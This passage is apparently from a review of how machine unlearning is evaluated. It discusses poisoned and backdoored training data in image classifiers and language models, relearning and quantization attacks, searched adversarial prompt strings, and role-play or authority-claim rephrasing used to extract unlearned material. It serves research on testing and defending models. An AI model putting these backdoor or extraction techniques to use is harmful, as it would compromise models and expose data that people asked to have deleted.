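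The eight methods cover most of the common approaches. Two continue training on the retain set, one of them with added noise. A third uses gradient ascent, and NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. EUk and CFk change only the last three layers. EUk retrains them from scratch, while CFk continues training them. SCRUB pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's outputs on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. SSD shrinks the parameters that are unusually important for the forget set.

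None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison. The table gives the accuracy of the image classifiers on clean test images after indiscriminate poisoning and ten passes of unlearning. The last column shows the residual share for the larger attack.

| Model | 750 planted images | 1,250 planted images | Accuracy loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 81.7% | 69.6% | 100% |
| Retrained | 89.2% | 89.2% | 0% |
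| Further training on the retain set | 87.7% | 86.7% | 13% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% | 26% |
| CFk | 71.2% | 63.8% | 130% |
| EUk | 49.9% | 43.3% | 234% |
| Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% | 404% |

Shares above 100% mean that unlearning left the classifier less accurate than the poison had, so they reflect damage to the classifier more than the poison's influence. By Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, SCRUB recovered half of the lost accuracy with 750 planted images and about three quarters with 1,250, although they write that it fails completely against this attack.

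The retrained models' accuracy rises from 87.0% after two passes to 89.2% after ten, so they apparently had no more passes than the unlearning methods, although the original model had 100. If so, they don't match the original training procedure. Unlearning would also have saved no computation, because retraining gave higher accuracy than every method at the same number of passes.

Methods that worked against one kind of poison did not reliably work against the others. Further training on the retain set repaired most of the damage from indiscriminate poison but usually failed against targeted and Gaussian poison. Gradient ascent reduced the effects of both of these in the image classifier but not in GPT-2, and it lowered the classifier's accuracy by well over 10 points. Two methods weakened Gaussian poison in a GPT-2 model that chose between labels but did not remove the "Disney" backdoor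 from one that wrote its answers.

The targeted attack often failed before any unlearning. The researchers tried it on 100 randomly chosen test images, and in 71.2% of cases the poisoned model still classified the target correctly, so those cases can't test unlearning.

### Measuring a trace of random noise

Gaussian poison has an advantage that no other test described so far has: probability theory supplies the reference, so the evaluator doesn't need a retrained model. The evaluator adds random noise ξ with standard deviation ε to some training images and keeps a record of it. After training, the evaluator takes the clean version of each image and calculates g, the direction in which changing the pixels would increase the model's error fastest. The score for the image is

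I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖),

which measures how well the two directions line up. A model that never trained on the noise can't have a g that depends on it, so its scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noisy images shifts the mean.

In one example with 750 noisy images, the mean was 0.35 away from zero before unlearning and 0.23 away after noisy training on the retain set. With noise the model had never seen, the mean was 0.01. About two thirds of the shift remained, although this method did best against Gaussian poison on CIFAR-10. The standard error of a mean over 750 images is 1/√750, or about 0.04, so chance can't explain the remaining shift.

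The trace is much harder to detect in a single image. A test with a 1% false alarm rate detects 2.4% of the noisy images when the shift is 0.35 and 1.8% when it is 0.23. An ordinary membership inference test detected so little even before unlearning that passing it, as most methods did, was almost no evidence that unlearning had worked.

The evaluator should look for shifts in both directions. Pawelczyk and colleagues count only scores above a threshold as signs of remaining poison. A method such as gradient ascent, which uses the noisy images themselves, could push the mean score below zero. The resulting model would still depend on the noise, but the one-sided test would miss that dependence.

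The hospital could use this test only if it had added the noise before training. For text, the researchers added noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. The hospital could do the same to a few hundred letters in every future training run and later check whether its unlearning method removes the trace. This would test the unlearning method but not the removal of the 200 withdrawn letters.

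### Why training on clean data may not remove poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two reasons for the failures. The first is that poison moves a model's parameters further than the same amount of ordinary data does, so a method that uses little computation can't move them all the way back. They found this in a simple classifier built on features from a ResNet-18.

The second is that poison moves the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affect. Suppose a simple model has one parameter for every word, and its prediction is the sum of the parameters for the words in a letter. "Velmora" occurs only in the planted letters. Clean letters produce no gradient for that parameter, so further training on them leaves it where the poison put it. A retrained model's parameter for "velmora" would still have its starting value. In a linear regression experiment, the direction needed to undo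 the poison was nearly at right angles to the direction of training on clean data.

Both experiments used much simpler models than the ones that failed, so the explanations are plausible for neural networks but not established. If the second explanation is right, methods need to use the planted examples themselves, and training longer on the retain set won't help much.

### When developers find only part of the poison

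Researchers who poison training data for a test know which examples they poisoned, but a developer who is attacked usually doesn't have a complete list. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, study how to repair a model when the developer has found only some of the manipulated examples.

Suppose an attacker plants 500 letters and the hospital finds 50 of them. Retraining without those 50 removes their influence exactly, as the definition of unlearning requires. But the new model still trains on the other 450 and learns the same trigger. The hospital wants a model trained without all 500, but it can't produce one because it doesn't know which letters to leave out. Only researchers who planted the poison can train that reference model.

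Goel and colleagues gave 500 CIFAR-10 images a small patch of white pixels and a wrong label, so that classifiers learned to assign this label to any image with the patch. Retraining did not help until the researchers removed at least 80% of the poisoned images. With about 100 of them left, 0.2% of the training data, the classifiers still learned to associate the patch with the wrong label.

SSD removed the backdoor when given only 10% of the poisoned images. That makes it a good repair method, but it removed more than the influence of those images, since a model retrained without them would still have the backdoor. It also lowered accuracy on other images by about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100.

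In a second test, the researchers swapped the labels of half of the cat and dog images. Retraining now improved steadily as they identified more of the wrong labels, while SSD failed completely. They calculated the ratio of each parameter's importance for the forget set to its importance for the retain set. A few parameters had ratios of around 800 with the white patch, but none reached 200 with the swapped labels. SSD can shrink a few parameters that carry a trigger, but this doesn't work if the effect is spread over many.

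### Whether newer methods do better

Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, improved SSD for cases where only some of the poison has been identified, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, showed that Potion works well for triggers but badly damages models when the wrong labels are random.

Their own method, REM, first adds new neurons to the model and uses NPO to remove what the original part learned from the identified examples. It then trains the enlarged model on all the data and sends every identified example through the same group of new neurons. The undiscovered examples tend to rely on these neurons too, because training on them has the same effect on the model. Finally, REM deletes the new neurons.

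The researchers corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a trigger, swapped classes or random wrong labels, and identified between 10% and 100% of them. These are averages over all three kinds of corruption and ten levels of identification:

| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly | Clean test images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retrained without the identified images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
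| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

REM did much better than retraining here, but the retrained row is the right reference only when the researchers had identified all the corrupted images. The averages don't show how close REM comes to a model trained without any of those images, or how much the kind of corruption matters. When half of a set of random wrong labels is found, retraining can repair about that half, but a model can still learn the whole trigger from the undiscovered half of a set of trigger images.

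Schoepf and colleagues tested only image classifiers and did not use the targeted, indiscriminate or Gaussian poisons, so it is unclear whether REM would succeed where the eight earlier methods failed. *MUBox* (2025), which compares unlearning methods and assumes the developer has identified the poison, also found that success varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings.

For language models, *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) has a poisoned model describe its own trigger, then uses that description to unlearn the backdoor. This reduced the success rate of five backdoors to between 0% and 5.1%, compared with 36% to 100% when the trigger came from an automated search. These are large improvements in safety, but to count as removing the poisoned data's influence, the rates would also have to match those of retrained models.

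*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent to poisoned text-summarization models. Every ten steps, the method checks the model on clean documents and returns to the previous version if performance has fallen below 95% of the original. This rule protects the model's usefulness, but it can end unlearning while much of the poison's effect remains, so that effect needs to be tested separately.

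### Traits and watermarks in generated text

A planted effect doesn't have to be visible in the training examples. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They instructed a language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The second model sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

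This could be a demanding test of unlearning. The forget set would be the number sequences, and the evaluator would count how often each model names the cat. The reference models would need the same fine-tuning on numbers generated by a model without the instruction, because some models name the cat anyway. The 2026 paper's title attributes the trait's transfer to low-rank adaptation, so whether there is anything to unlearn may depend on the fine-tuning method.

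Watermarks could provide a similar test. Some text generators use a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two lists at every step, and slightly favour one list. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. A model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the same preference. If each list contains half of the tokens, a model without this influence should choose about 5,000 favoured tokens out of 10,000. If the choices are independent, the standard deviation is 50, so 5,200 would be strong evidence of influence. Real text repeats itself and some words are common, so the evaluator should also compare the count with counts from many random, unused keys.

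A company that watermarked its reasoning traces could run this count on a competitor's model before and after unlearning. The result would show whether the model had lost its preference for certain tokens, but it might still have the mathematical ability it learned from the same traces. TOFU, MUSE and the poisoning experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues include neither a hidden trait nor a watermark.

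### From planted effects to natural abilities

A method that leaves a backdoor in place has failed to remove the influence of the planted examples, whatever it scores on other tests. It may still work on ordinary data. If poison moves a model further and in more unusual directions, removing its influence by training on clean data is harder than removing that of 200 typical letters. But *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that slightly altered inputs can reveal differences between unlearned and retrained models even when all the training data are clean.

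Success on a planted effect is harder to generalize. Attackers choose triggers that have little to do with the rest of the data, so a retrained model hardly shows the effect, and a method can remove it completely without removing much more than retraining would. Mathematical ability usually has many sources. In the earlier example, retrained models still solved 48% of the problems, so a method should remove only as much of the ability as retraining does. A method that removes everything connected with the forget set could pass the trigger test but remove too much mathematical ability.

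Effects may also differ in how many parameters they depend on. SSD could remove a trigger that depended on a few parameters but not a confusion between cats and dogs that was spread over many. A general skill is probably more like the confusion, although nobody has shown this for reasoning learned from traces. An evaluator trying to predict how a method will handle such skills should therefore plant spread-out effects as well as triggers.

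Researchers could test the prediction by adding a trigger to some of the unauthorized mathematics traces, training models with and without all the traces, and applying many unlearning methods to the models trained with them. If the methods that removed most of the trigger's effect also came closest to the retrained models' mathematics scores, planted effects would be a useful substitute for slower tests of ability. The existing results give little reason to expect this, since several methods that removed one kind of poison failed to remove another.

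## Trying to recover the forgotten material from both models

An evaluator can also try to recover the forgotten answers, for example by training the unlearned model a little further, storing its parameters less precisely, or asking each question in many different ways. Answers that return may have been in the model all along, or the test may have supplied them. The evaluator therefore has to run the same test on the retrained model and count only the recovery beyond that model's.

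This rule follows from the definition of unlearning. If unlearned and retrained models have the same probability distribution, they still do after identical treatment. The (ε, δ) inequalities also still hold, because S can be any property of a model, including "outputs patient 17's diagnosis after an hour of training on public medical articles".

Suppose the hospital trains its models further on such articles and repeats its 100 questions about the withdrawn letters:

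| Model | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 90 |
| Retrained | 15 | 20 |
| Unlearned | 15 | 41 |

The unlearned model gained 26 points, but the retrained model gained 5 without having seen the letters. The residual share rose from zero before the extra training to (41 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 30%, after it.

It is better to compare the final scores than the gains. A model that refused every question at first and then rose from 0 to 20 would have gained four times as much as the retrained model but reached the same score. The extra training may only have undone the refusals. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also calls such gains hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies, and compares methods at points where their accuracy on the forgotten material is nearly equal.

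### Retrained models recover too

Without a retrained model for comparison, an evaluator can easily mistake what a model learns during an attack for something it had retained. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports relearning attacks on image classifiers that had unlearned a class and on classifiers retrained without it. Before the attacks, the retrained classifiers recognized none of the class's images, and those unlearned with SCRUB recognized about 1%. The table shows results after relearning, which appear to be averages over several forgotten classes.

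| Dataset and attack | Retrained | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, earlier attack | 65.9% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10, new attack | 12.4% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-100, earlier attack | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-100, new attack | 23.3% | 41.2% |
| TinyImageNet, earlier attack | 84.6% | 77.0% |
| TinyImageNet, new attack | 84.6% | 68.8% |

In the first row, SCRUB's rise from 1% to 24% is not evidence of hidden memory, because the retrained classifiers reached 66%. SCRUB recovered more than the retrained classifiers only on CIFAR-100 with the new attack, so only that row suggests remaining influence. In the other rows, unlearning may have made the class harder to relearn, which is also a difference from retraining but not a sign of memory.

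*UNO* (2025) applies the same rule to image generators, using 20 examples and 50 training steps. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits and more on photographs of celebrities. Each result comes from a single run and 128 generated images, so small differences could be due to chance.

Language models can also learn about a forget set from text outside it. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have been trained on it. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the others improved significantly. They attribute this to accidental patterns in the benchmark; for example, right answers might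 be more specific than wrong ones. There are ten questions about each author, so if the training and test sets included questions about the same author, some of the gain could also come from facts learned about that author. Either way, an evaluator who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could wrongly conclude that the training had recovered forgotten material.

Some recoveries are too large for this explanation. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU. The model answered 29.9% of the test questions correctly. After training on five examples from the retain set, it answered 62.4% correctly, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples can hardly teach that much biology, but they could teach a model to use knowledge it already has. As a rough comparison, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained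 on filtered data resisted much longer training on hazardous texts, so a model that had never seen such texts would probably not have jumped to 62%.

### Relearning from harmless text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (ICLR 2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues tried to rule out new learning by choosing training text that did not contain the answers. They trained Phi-1.5 on TOFU and used gradient ascent to unlearn ten authors. They then trained the unlearned model on questions that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked it to name the authors' other books. As a control, they gave the same training to the original Phi-1.5, which had not been trained on any of the authors.

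| Steps of further training | Unlearned model names a missing book | Ready-made model does |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 0% |
| 30 | 40% | 0% |
| 48 | 30% | 0% |
| 60 | 20% | 0% |

The control shows that the training text did not reveal the titles. A retrained reference would also have learned about TOFU's other 190 authors, but that would hardly help it produce a title such as "Le Petit Sultan". The recovered titles are therefore good evidence of remaining influence. However, the test covers only ten authors, so 40% probably means four of them.

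Recovery was easier after less unlearning, with success rates above 70%. Too much further training lowered the success rate because the model began to imitate the one title it was shown. An evaluator should therefore try several training lengths for every model, including the reference, and use each model's best result. If only the unlearned model were tested at several lengths, it would have more chances to succeed than the reference.

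Other experiments in the paper are harder to interpret because they lack such a control. In one, the researchers removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the Harry Potter text they used for relearning, and the model still recovered the name. But they had started from Llama-2, whose original training data almost certainly included Hermione's name, so a reference model made from the same Llama-2 would have learned it too.

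In another experiment, they unlearned hazardous biology and cyber security texts and then trained on general articles about related topics. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10:

| Zephyr 7B, unlearned with | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 | 6.13 |
| KL minimization | 2.19 | 6.14 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 | 5.87 |

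The original model scored 5.92, so three of the five models finished with better scores than before unlearning. The articles, or the extra training in general, may have improved the answers regardless of what the models remembered. Giving the same training to the original model would show the size of this improvement, and giving it to a model trained on filtered data would show how much of the recovery requires no memory of the forgotten material.

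A simpler experiment suggests why training on harmless text can recover unlearned material. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearned those lists until the model never produced the pair. When they then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", it began producing "Mark" again as well. Unlearning had made both names less likely without removing the link between them.

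Recovery depended heavily on how often the pair had occurred in the original data. After 17 steps of further training, the pair returned in 100% of tests when it had occurred seven times, 23% when it had occurred three times, and none when it had occurred once. Many of the hospital's 200 letters occur only once, so a relearning test might recover nothing from them even if some of their influence remained.

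Unrelated text had a small effect. Gibberish brought the pair back in 9% of tests and lists of women's names in 20%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such failures to syntax, the way sentences are built. If that is right, an evaluator who avoids only related topics may still choose text that triggers recovery. *BLUR* (2025) tests texts at three levels of relevance. The least relevant is 20 paragraphs of meaningless Latin-like filler. Filler can't teach a model a patient's diagnosis, so if the diagnosis returns after training on it, it was probably in the model already.

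### Recovery after quantization

Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. It uses no new text, so it can't teach a model anything about the forget set, but it can undo small changes made by unlearning. For example, if unlearning lowers a parameter from 0.431 in the original model to 0.418, rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns both values into 0.4.

If unlearning changes parameters by about 0.005 and the rounding step is 0.1, only about one parameter in twenty rounds to a different value. The quantized unlearned model may then behave much like the quantized original. Methods that minimize parameter changes to protect the model's other abilities are the most prone to this problem.

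Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that compressing a model after unlearning can bring back the forgotten material. Developers could do this by accident, because they often compress large models before putting them into use, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). The hospital should therefore test the version it will run.

The retrained model is still needed for comparison, because rounding the weights disturbs it too. Rounding could make the model less likely to refuse, so that it guesses more often and is sometimes right. If the retrained model's score rises from 15 to 18 after quantization, the same rise in the unlearned model is not evidence that it retained the forgotten material.

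### When a prompt or a question format supplies the result

Prompts can add information too. Feng and colleagues examine attacks in which a program searches for a 100-token string that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before each question. In Łucki and colleagues' experiments, such strings raised accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 four-option questions about hazardous biology.

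Feng and colleagues estimate that storing the correct answers would take 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55, or about 1,430 bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the 100-token string can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. The true requirement is lower, because guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. In theory, about 380 bits are enough for 55% accuracy.

This shows that the answers could fit into the string, but not that they were there. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had little chance to collect the answers to the other 1,290. To test whether a string could carry answers, Feng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the test questions until it had memorized them, then used this model and seven questions to search for a string. The string raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8% when placed before the questions. It may have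 carried answers, or it may simply have made the small model better at multiple-choice tests. Either explanation is a problem for an unlearning evaluation, because the score rose by 14 points in a model that had no unlearned memory to recover.

The test format also affects whether unlearning appears to have worked. With a string of this kind, an unlearned model reached 53.9% when it only had to pick a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. After further training, unlearned models returned to the original model's accuracy when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when it compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially if they had been unlearned with NPO. Similarly, Hu and colleagues could restore multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions in their tests of RMU. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal,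 2025) also reports that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning, and that resistance to training on related text differs from resistance to training on other topics.

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. An evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible, and it should cover the ways in which people will actually use the model. In practice, they ask researchers to:

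- state a limit on how much information a test may add, even if they can measure it only roughly;
- report results for several question formats; and
- count text that a model has still memorized as proof of failure, without treating the absence of memorization as proof of success.

A retrained reference helps with the first principle, since both models receive the same added information. If the string was found by search, the evaluator must run a separate search on the reference with the same number of attempts, because a string fitted to the unlearned model may not work on another model even if both contain the same amount of information. The reference doesn't solve the problem of formats, so the evaluator has to repeat the comparison in each format.

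Their critique makes many reported failures of unlearning uncertain, but it doesn't show that unlearning succeeded in those cases. They tested few methods and only academic benchmarks, and they present their results as proof that the flaws exist, not as an estimate of how common the flaws are.

### Matching the outputs of a model that never saw the data

A recovery test can also reveal differences between models that give almost identical answers. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. They trained the reference model on only the English, so Korean was the material to forget.

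They then trained the original model to give every possible next token the same probability as the retrained model did, on both English and Korean text. This is close to an ideal unlearning method because its target is the retrained model's outputs. They trained a new, randomly initialized model the same way. After training, both models matched the retrained model's outputs almost perfectly.

Next, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at ten different learning rates and compared each model's best result. The model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the reference, while the model that had started from random parameters learned it about as slowly as the reference. A second experiment, in which larger models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, showed the same pattern.

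Matching outputs therefore showed only that the model behaved like the reference on the texts the researchers used. Its parameters still made Korean easier to learn than the reference's did. Under the definition by Ginart and colleagues, that is a failure, since the speed of relearning is a property of the model like any other. This may matter little for a hospital whose users can only ask questions, but it matters much more if the hospital publishes the parameters or lets others train the model further.

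Given the comparison with the random start, the advantage probably came from the original model's parameters. But that model had also trained for longer overall, and longer training might itself make a new language easier to learn. Testing a model trained for just as long on English and, say, Finnish, and then matched to the reference in the same way, would separate the two explanations.

The researchers turned the finding into a method. First they suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method. Then they train a fresh model to imitate the result, which costs a great deal of computation. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the suppressed model instead of starting afresh:

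damaged parameters = (1 − α) · suppressed parameters + α · β · random noise.

Setting α = 0 leaves the suppressed model unchanged, and setting α = β = 1 replaces its parameters with random ones. The damaged model then learns to imitate the suppressed one. A larger α slowed relearning but required more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation retraining required.

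These results concern whole abilities in small models. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with hazardous knowledge, UNDO also slowed relearning, but accuracy on a general knowledge test was 4.88% lower on average. Slow relearning is not enough to show that the influence is gone. A model can pick up traits from another model's outputs, as in the experiment with number sequences and cats, so UNDO's imitation step may pass on some of what it is meant to remove.

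### Leakage under strategic questioning

Most users cannot change a model's parameters, but they can rephrase their questions. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether rephrasing could recover unlearned material from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU. The researchers used four methods to unlearn two invented authors, then asked the 40 questions about them in eight styles, such as role-play, claims of authority and multiple choice. A second language model rewrote the prompts that failed and retried them. A third, trained on TOFU, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and the researchers counted scores above 0.2 as leakage.

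| Method | Forget quality | Average leakage | Lowest and highest by style |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5–87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0–85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0–90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0–95.0% |

An "unprotected base model" leaked in 87.5% of cases. The paper does not define the term, but it presumably means the model trained on TOFU before any unlearning. By this measure, unlearning seems to have achieved very little, even though SimNPO had almost perfect forget quality, the p-value for similarity to a retrained model.

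Neither the paper nor its appendices report a leakage rate for a retrained model, so the excess over retraining is unknown. If a retrained model leaked in 10% of cases, SimNPO's residual share would be (74.7 − 10)/(87.5 − 10), or about 83%. If it leaked in 70%, the share would be about 27%.

A rate well above zero is plausible because some answers are easy to guess. In the paper's example of leakage, the model gives Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, Kuwait. The surname means "the Kuwaiti", so a model not trained on any information about him could well give the same answer. Another answer counted as a clear leak is that Basil is male.

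The scoring can also count a guess as a leak. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand and disagreed with the automatic verdict on three. Two were wrong answers that had been counted as leaks. In one of these, the model said that the author's parents were an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, and the answer scored 0.739. Retrained models often invent such plausible details. The third was a correct answer that was not counted as a leak because it scored 0.190, just below the threshold. The researchers did not choose the ten answers at random, so the overall error rate could be higher or lower than 30%.

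Gupta and colleagues also support the scores by reporting a correlation of 0.92 with ROUGE-L across all 1,280 answers. But wrong answers can have a high ROUGE-L, and the correlation would be just as high if the scoring model were mainly responding to wording.

Repeated attempts make false leaks more likely. If each answer from a retrained model had an independent 20% chance of wrongly counting as a leak, five attempts would produce at least one false leak about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The scores also guide how prompts are rewritten, so the search favours prompts that produce high-scoring answers, whether or not the model remembers anything.

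Some of the leaks are nevertheless convincing. A model unlearned with NPO reproduced, word for word, a 27-word sentence from the training data about how an author's parents had influenced his style. Another, unlearned with AltPO, named the right literary prize in the original wording. A retrained model is unlikely to do that by chance. The leaks also varied between methods, and the correlations between the methods' scores on the same questions and styles were at most 0.29. If easily guessed answers explained most of the leakage, the same questions should have leaked more consistently from all four models, although noise in the scores could hide some of that consistency.

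When the questions were plainly translated into seven languages, 33 of 1,116 answers, or 2.95%, counted as leaks. This rate is far lower than the others but not comparable with them, because this test used a different measure, ROUGE-L above 0.3. The paper describes how the researchers translated the questions but does not mention translating the reference answers. If those stayed in English, a correct answer in Japanese would have shared almost no words with them and would not have counted as a leak.

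The study shows that a model can score high on forget quality and still retain memorized sentences, but the leakage rates it reports don't measure how much of the forget set's influence remains. Measuring that requires comparing them with a retrained model's leakage rates. Computing forget quality already requires a retrained model, so researchers could ask it the same 40 questions in the same eight styles, with the same number of attempts.

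## What reviewers should require

Authors could have closed many of the gaps described so far before publication, often in a few hours of computing, because they already had a retrained model or could have trained a small one. Peer reviewers are well placed to ask for this. Yoon and colleagues propose a list for any paper that claims influence removal:

- The authors name their reference model and explain where it came from. Ideally they retrained it on the retain set with matching settings. If they couldn't, they use the strongest proxy available and state what it approximates and what it doesn't.
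- They report how far the unlearned model is from the reference, as well as its scores on questions about the forget set. They can compare probabilities, use two-sample tests or membership inference, and ask paraphrased and adversarial questions.
- They compare the model's usefulness with that of the reference.
- They test derived capabilities with new tasks, and try to recover the forgotten material from both models. If the forget set was poisoned, they measure the planted behaviour directly.

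Yoon and colleagues don't want to abolish simple scores such as ROUGE. They object to using them without a reference model.

A weak paper could still satisfy this list. Its authors could train only one reference model, choose the tolerance after seeing the results, and report a non-significant difference as a match.

### Four further requirements

The four requirements below follow from the problems with seeds, p-values and selective reporting in the experiments described earlier. The position paper does not propose them.

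Reviewers should require several references and several original models, each trained with its own seed. The range that should contain another retrained model with 95% probability extends about 3.0 standard deviations either side of the mean with five references, 2.4 with ten, and 2.1 with twenty. Five is therefore a reasonable minimum for small models, and going beyond ten adds little. If compute allows only one large reference, reviewers can accept a spread measured on smaller models, provided the paper discloses this.

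Reviewers should also require researchers to set a tolerance before they run the unlearning method. The tolerance should depend on how large a difference would matter to the people who asked for the deletion, and it has to be much smaller than the gap between the original and retrained models. That gap was 14 points in the example of the unauthorized mathematics traces, so a tolerance of 3 points would allow a residual share of up to 21%, and a model that had unlearned nothing would pass if the tolerance were 14.

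The third requirement is an equivalence test, because a non-significant difference doesn't show a match. The test assumes that the groups differ by more than the tolerance, and the authors have to disprove that. It usually consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. A model passes both if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance.

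Suppose five references average 48.0% on the mathematics problems with a standard deviation of 1.16, as before, and five unlearned models average 49.0% with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 90% interval for the difference is about −0.6 to 2.6 points. These results show equivalence within a tolerance of 3 points, but not within 2.

Suppose other authors train only two unlearned models and two retrained models, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in both groups. An ordinary test would find no significant difference unless the averages were at least 6.5 points apart, so they could easily report a match. In an equivalence test, their interval would extend 4.4 points either side of the measured difference, so it could not fit within a tolerance of 3 points even if the two averages were identical.

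Finally, the authors should choose their tests before they see any results from the unlearned model. Reviewers can check this if the authors publish a dated document listing the forget set, the search for copies, the tasks, the question formats, the number of attempts per question and the tolerances. The authors can still report tests they thought of later, if they label them as such. They should also adjust their method's settings on one forget set and report results on another, so that they can't just stop unlearning when the scores match the retrained model's.

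A claim of equivalence has to hold on every test in the document, so adding tests makes the claim harder to support. If the document lists all twenty tests that authors run, they gain nothing by reporting only the best five.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Influence removal, with a full reference | Several retrained references and several unlearned models, a search of the retain set for copies, and equivalence within the stated tolerance on the forget set, general usefulness, derived capabilities and recovery tests | "On the listed tests, the model is equivalent to models retrained without these data, within the stated tolerance." |
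| Influence removal, with a proxy | The same tests against the proxy, reasons for choosing it, and a statement of the influence it cannot reveal | "On the listed tests, the model matches [the proxy]. We have not compared it with a fully retrained model." |
| Output suppression alone | Attempts to extract the material from the complete system in the ways users could try, in several formats and languages, plus tests of usefulness | "The system did not disclose this material in N attempts of the listed kinds. The data may still influence it." |

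The wording in the last row should include the number of attempts because a few attempts are weak evidence. If a system discloses nothing in 100 independent attempts, its true disclosure rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. After 1,000 attempts, also without a disclosure, the upper limit is 0.3%. These limits apply only to attempts like those in the test, and a determined attacker may find a more effective approach.

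### The dispute over the word

Researchers disagree about whether suppression should be called unlearning. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of a specified dataset, and suggest calling the other goals suppression, obfuscation, editing or alignment. They argue that otherwise readers can't tell which guarantee a paper offers, and researchers end up judging methods with tests designed for a different goal. Methods that block answers do best when the benchmark counts blocked answers, so over time "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable blocking.

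Other researchers use "unlearning" for both removal and suppression, and add a qualifier. Ren and colleagues distinguish "removal-intended" from "suppression-intended" unlearning, because data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may only need to control outputs. Bogen and colleagues also deliberately define the term broadly, although they say suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning. Using one broad term avoids renaming a large literature, and Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise as long as each qualifier comes with its own guarantee and standard of evidence.

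The qualifiers Ren and colleagues use don't quite meet that condition, because they describe what a method is meant to do. Their paper classes gradient ascent and NPO as removal-intended, but Yoon and colleagues list both under output suppression because neither guarantees a match with retraining. A reviewer who read "removal-intended" as "removes" would be wrong about both methods.

A third view is that it's enough for the model not to answer. In many products the main danger is that users see private data, copyrighted passages or unsafe instructions, and developers can reduce that danger without access to the training data. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often sufficient, but not if the application also requires removing the data's influence, or if later changes to the model could bring the material back. Bogen and colleagues say it depends on the reason for the request. If someone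 never consented to the use of their data, they write, suppressing outputs might not be a relevant remedy.

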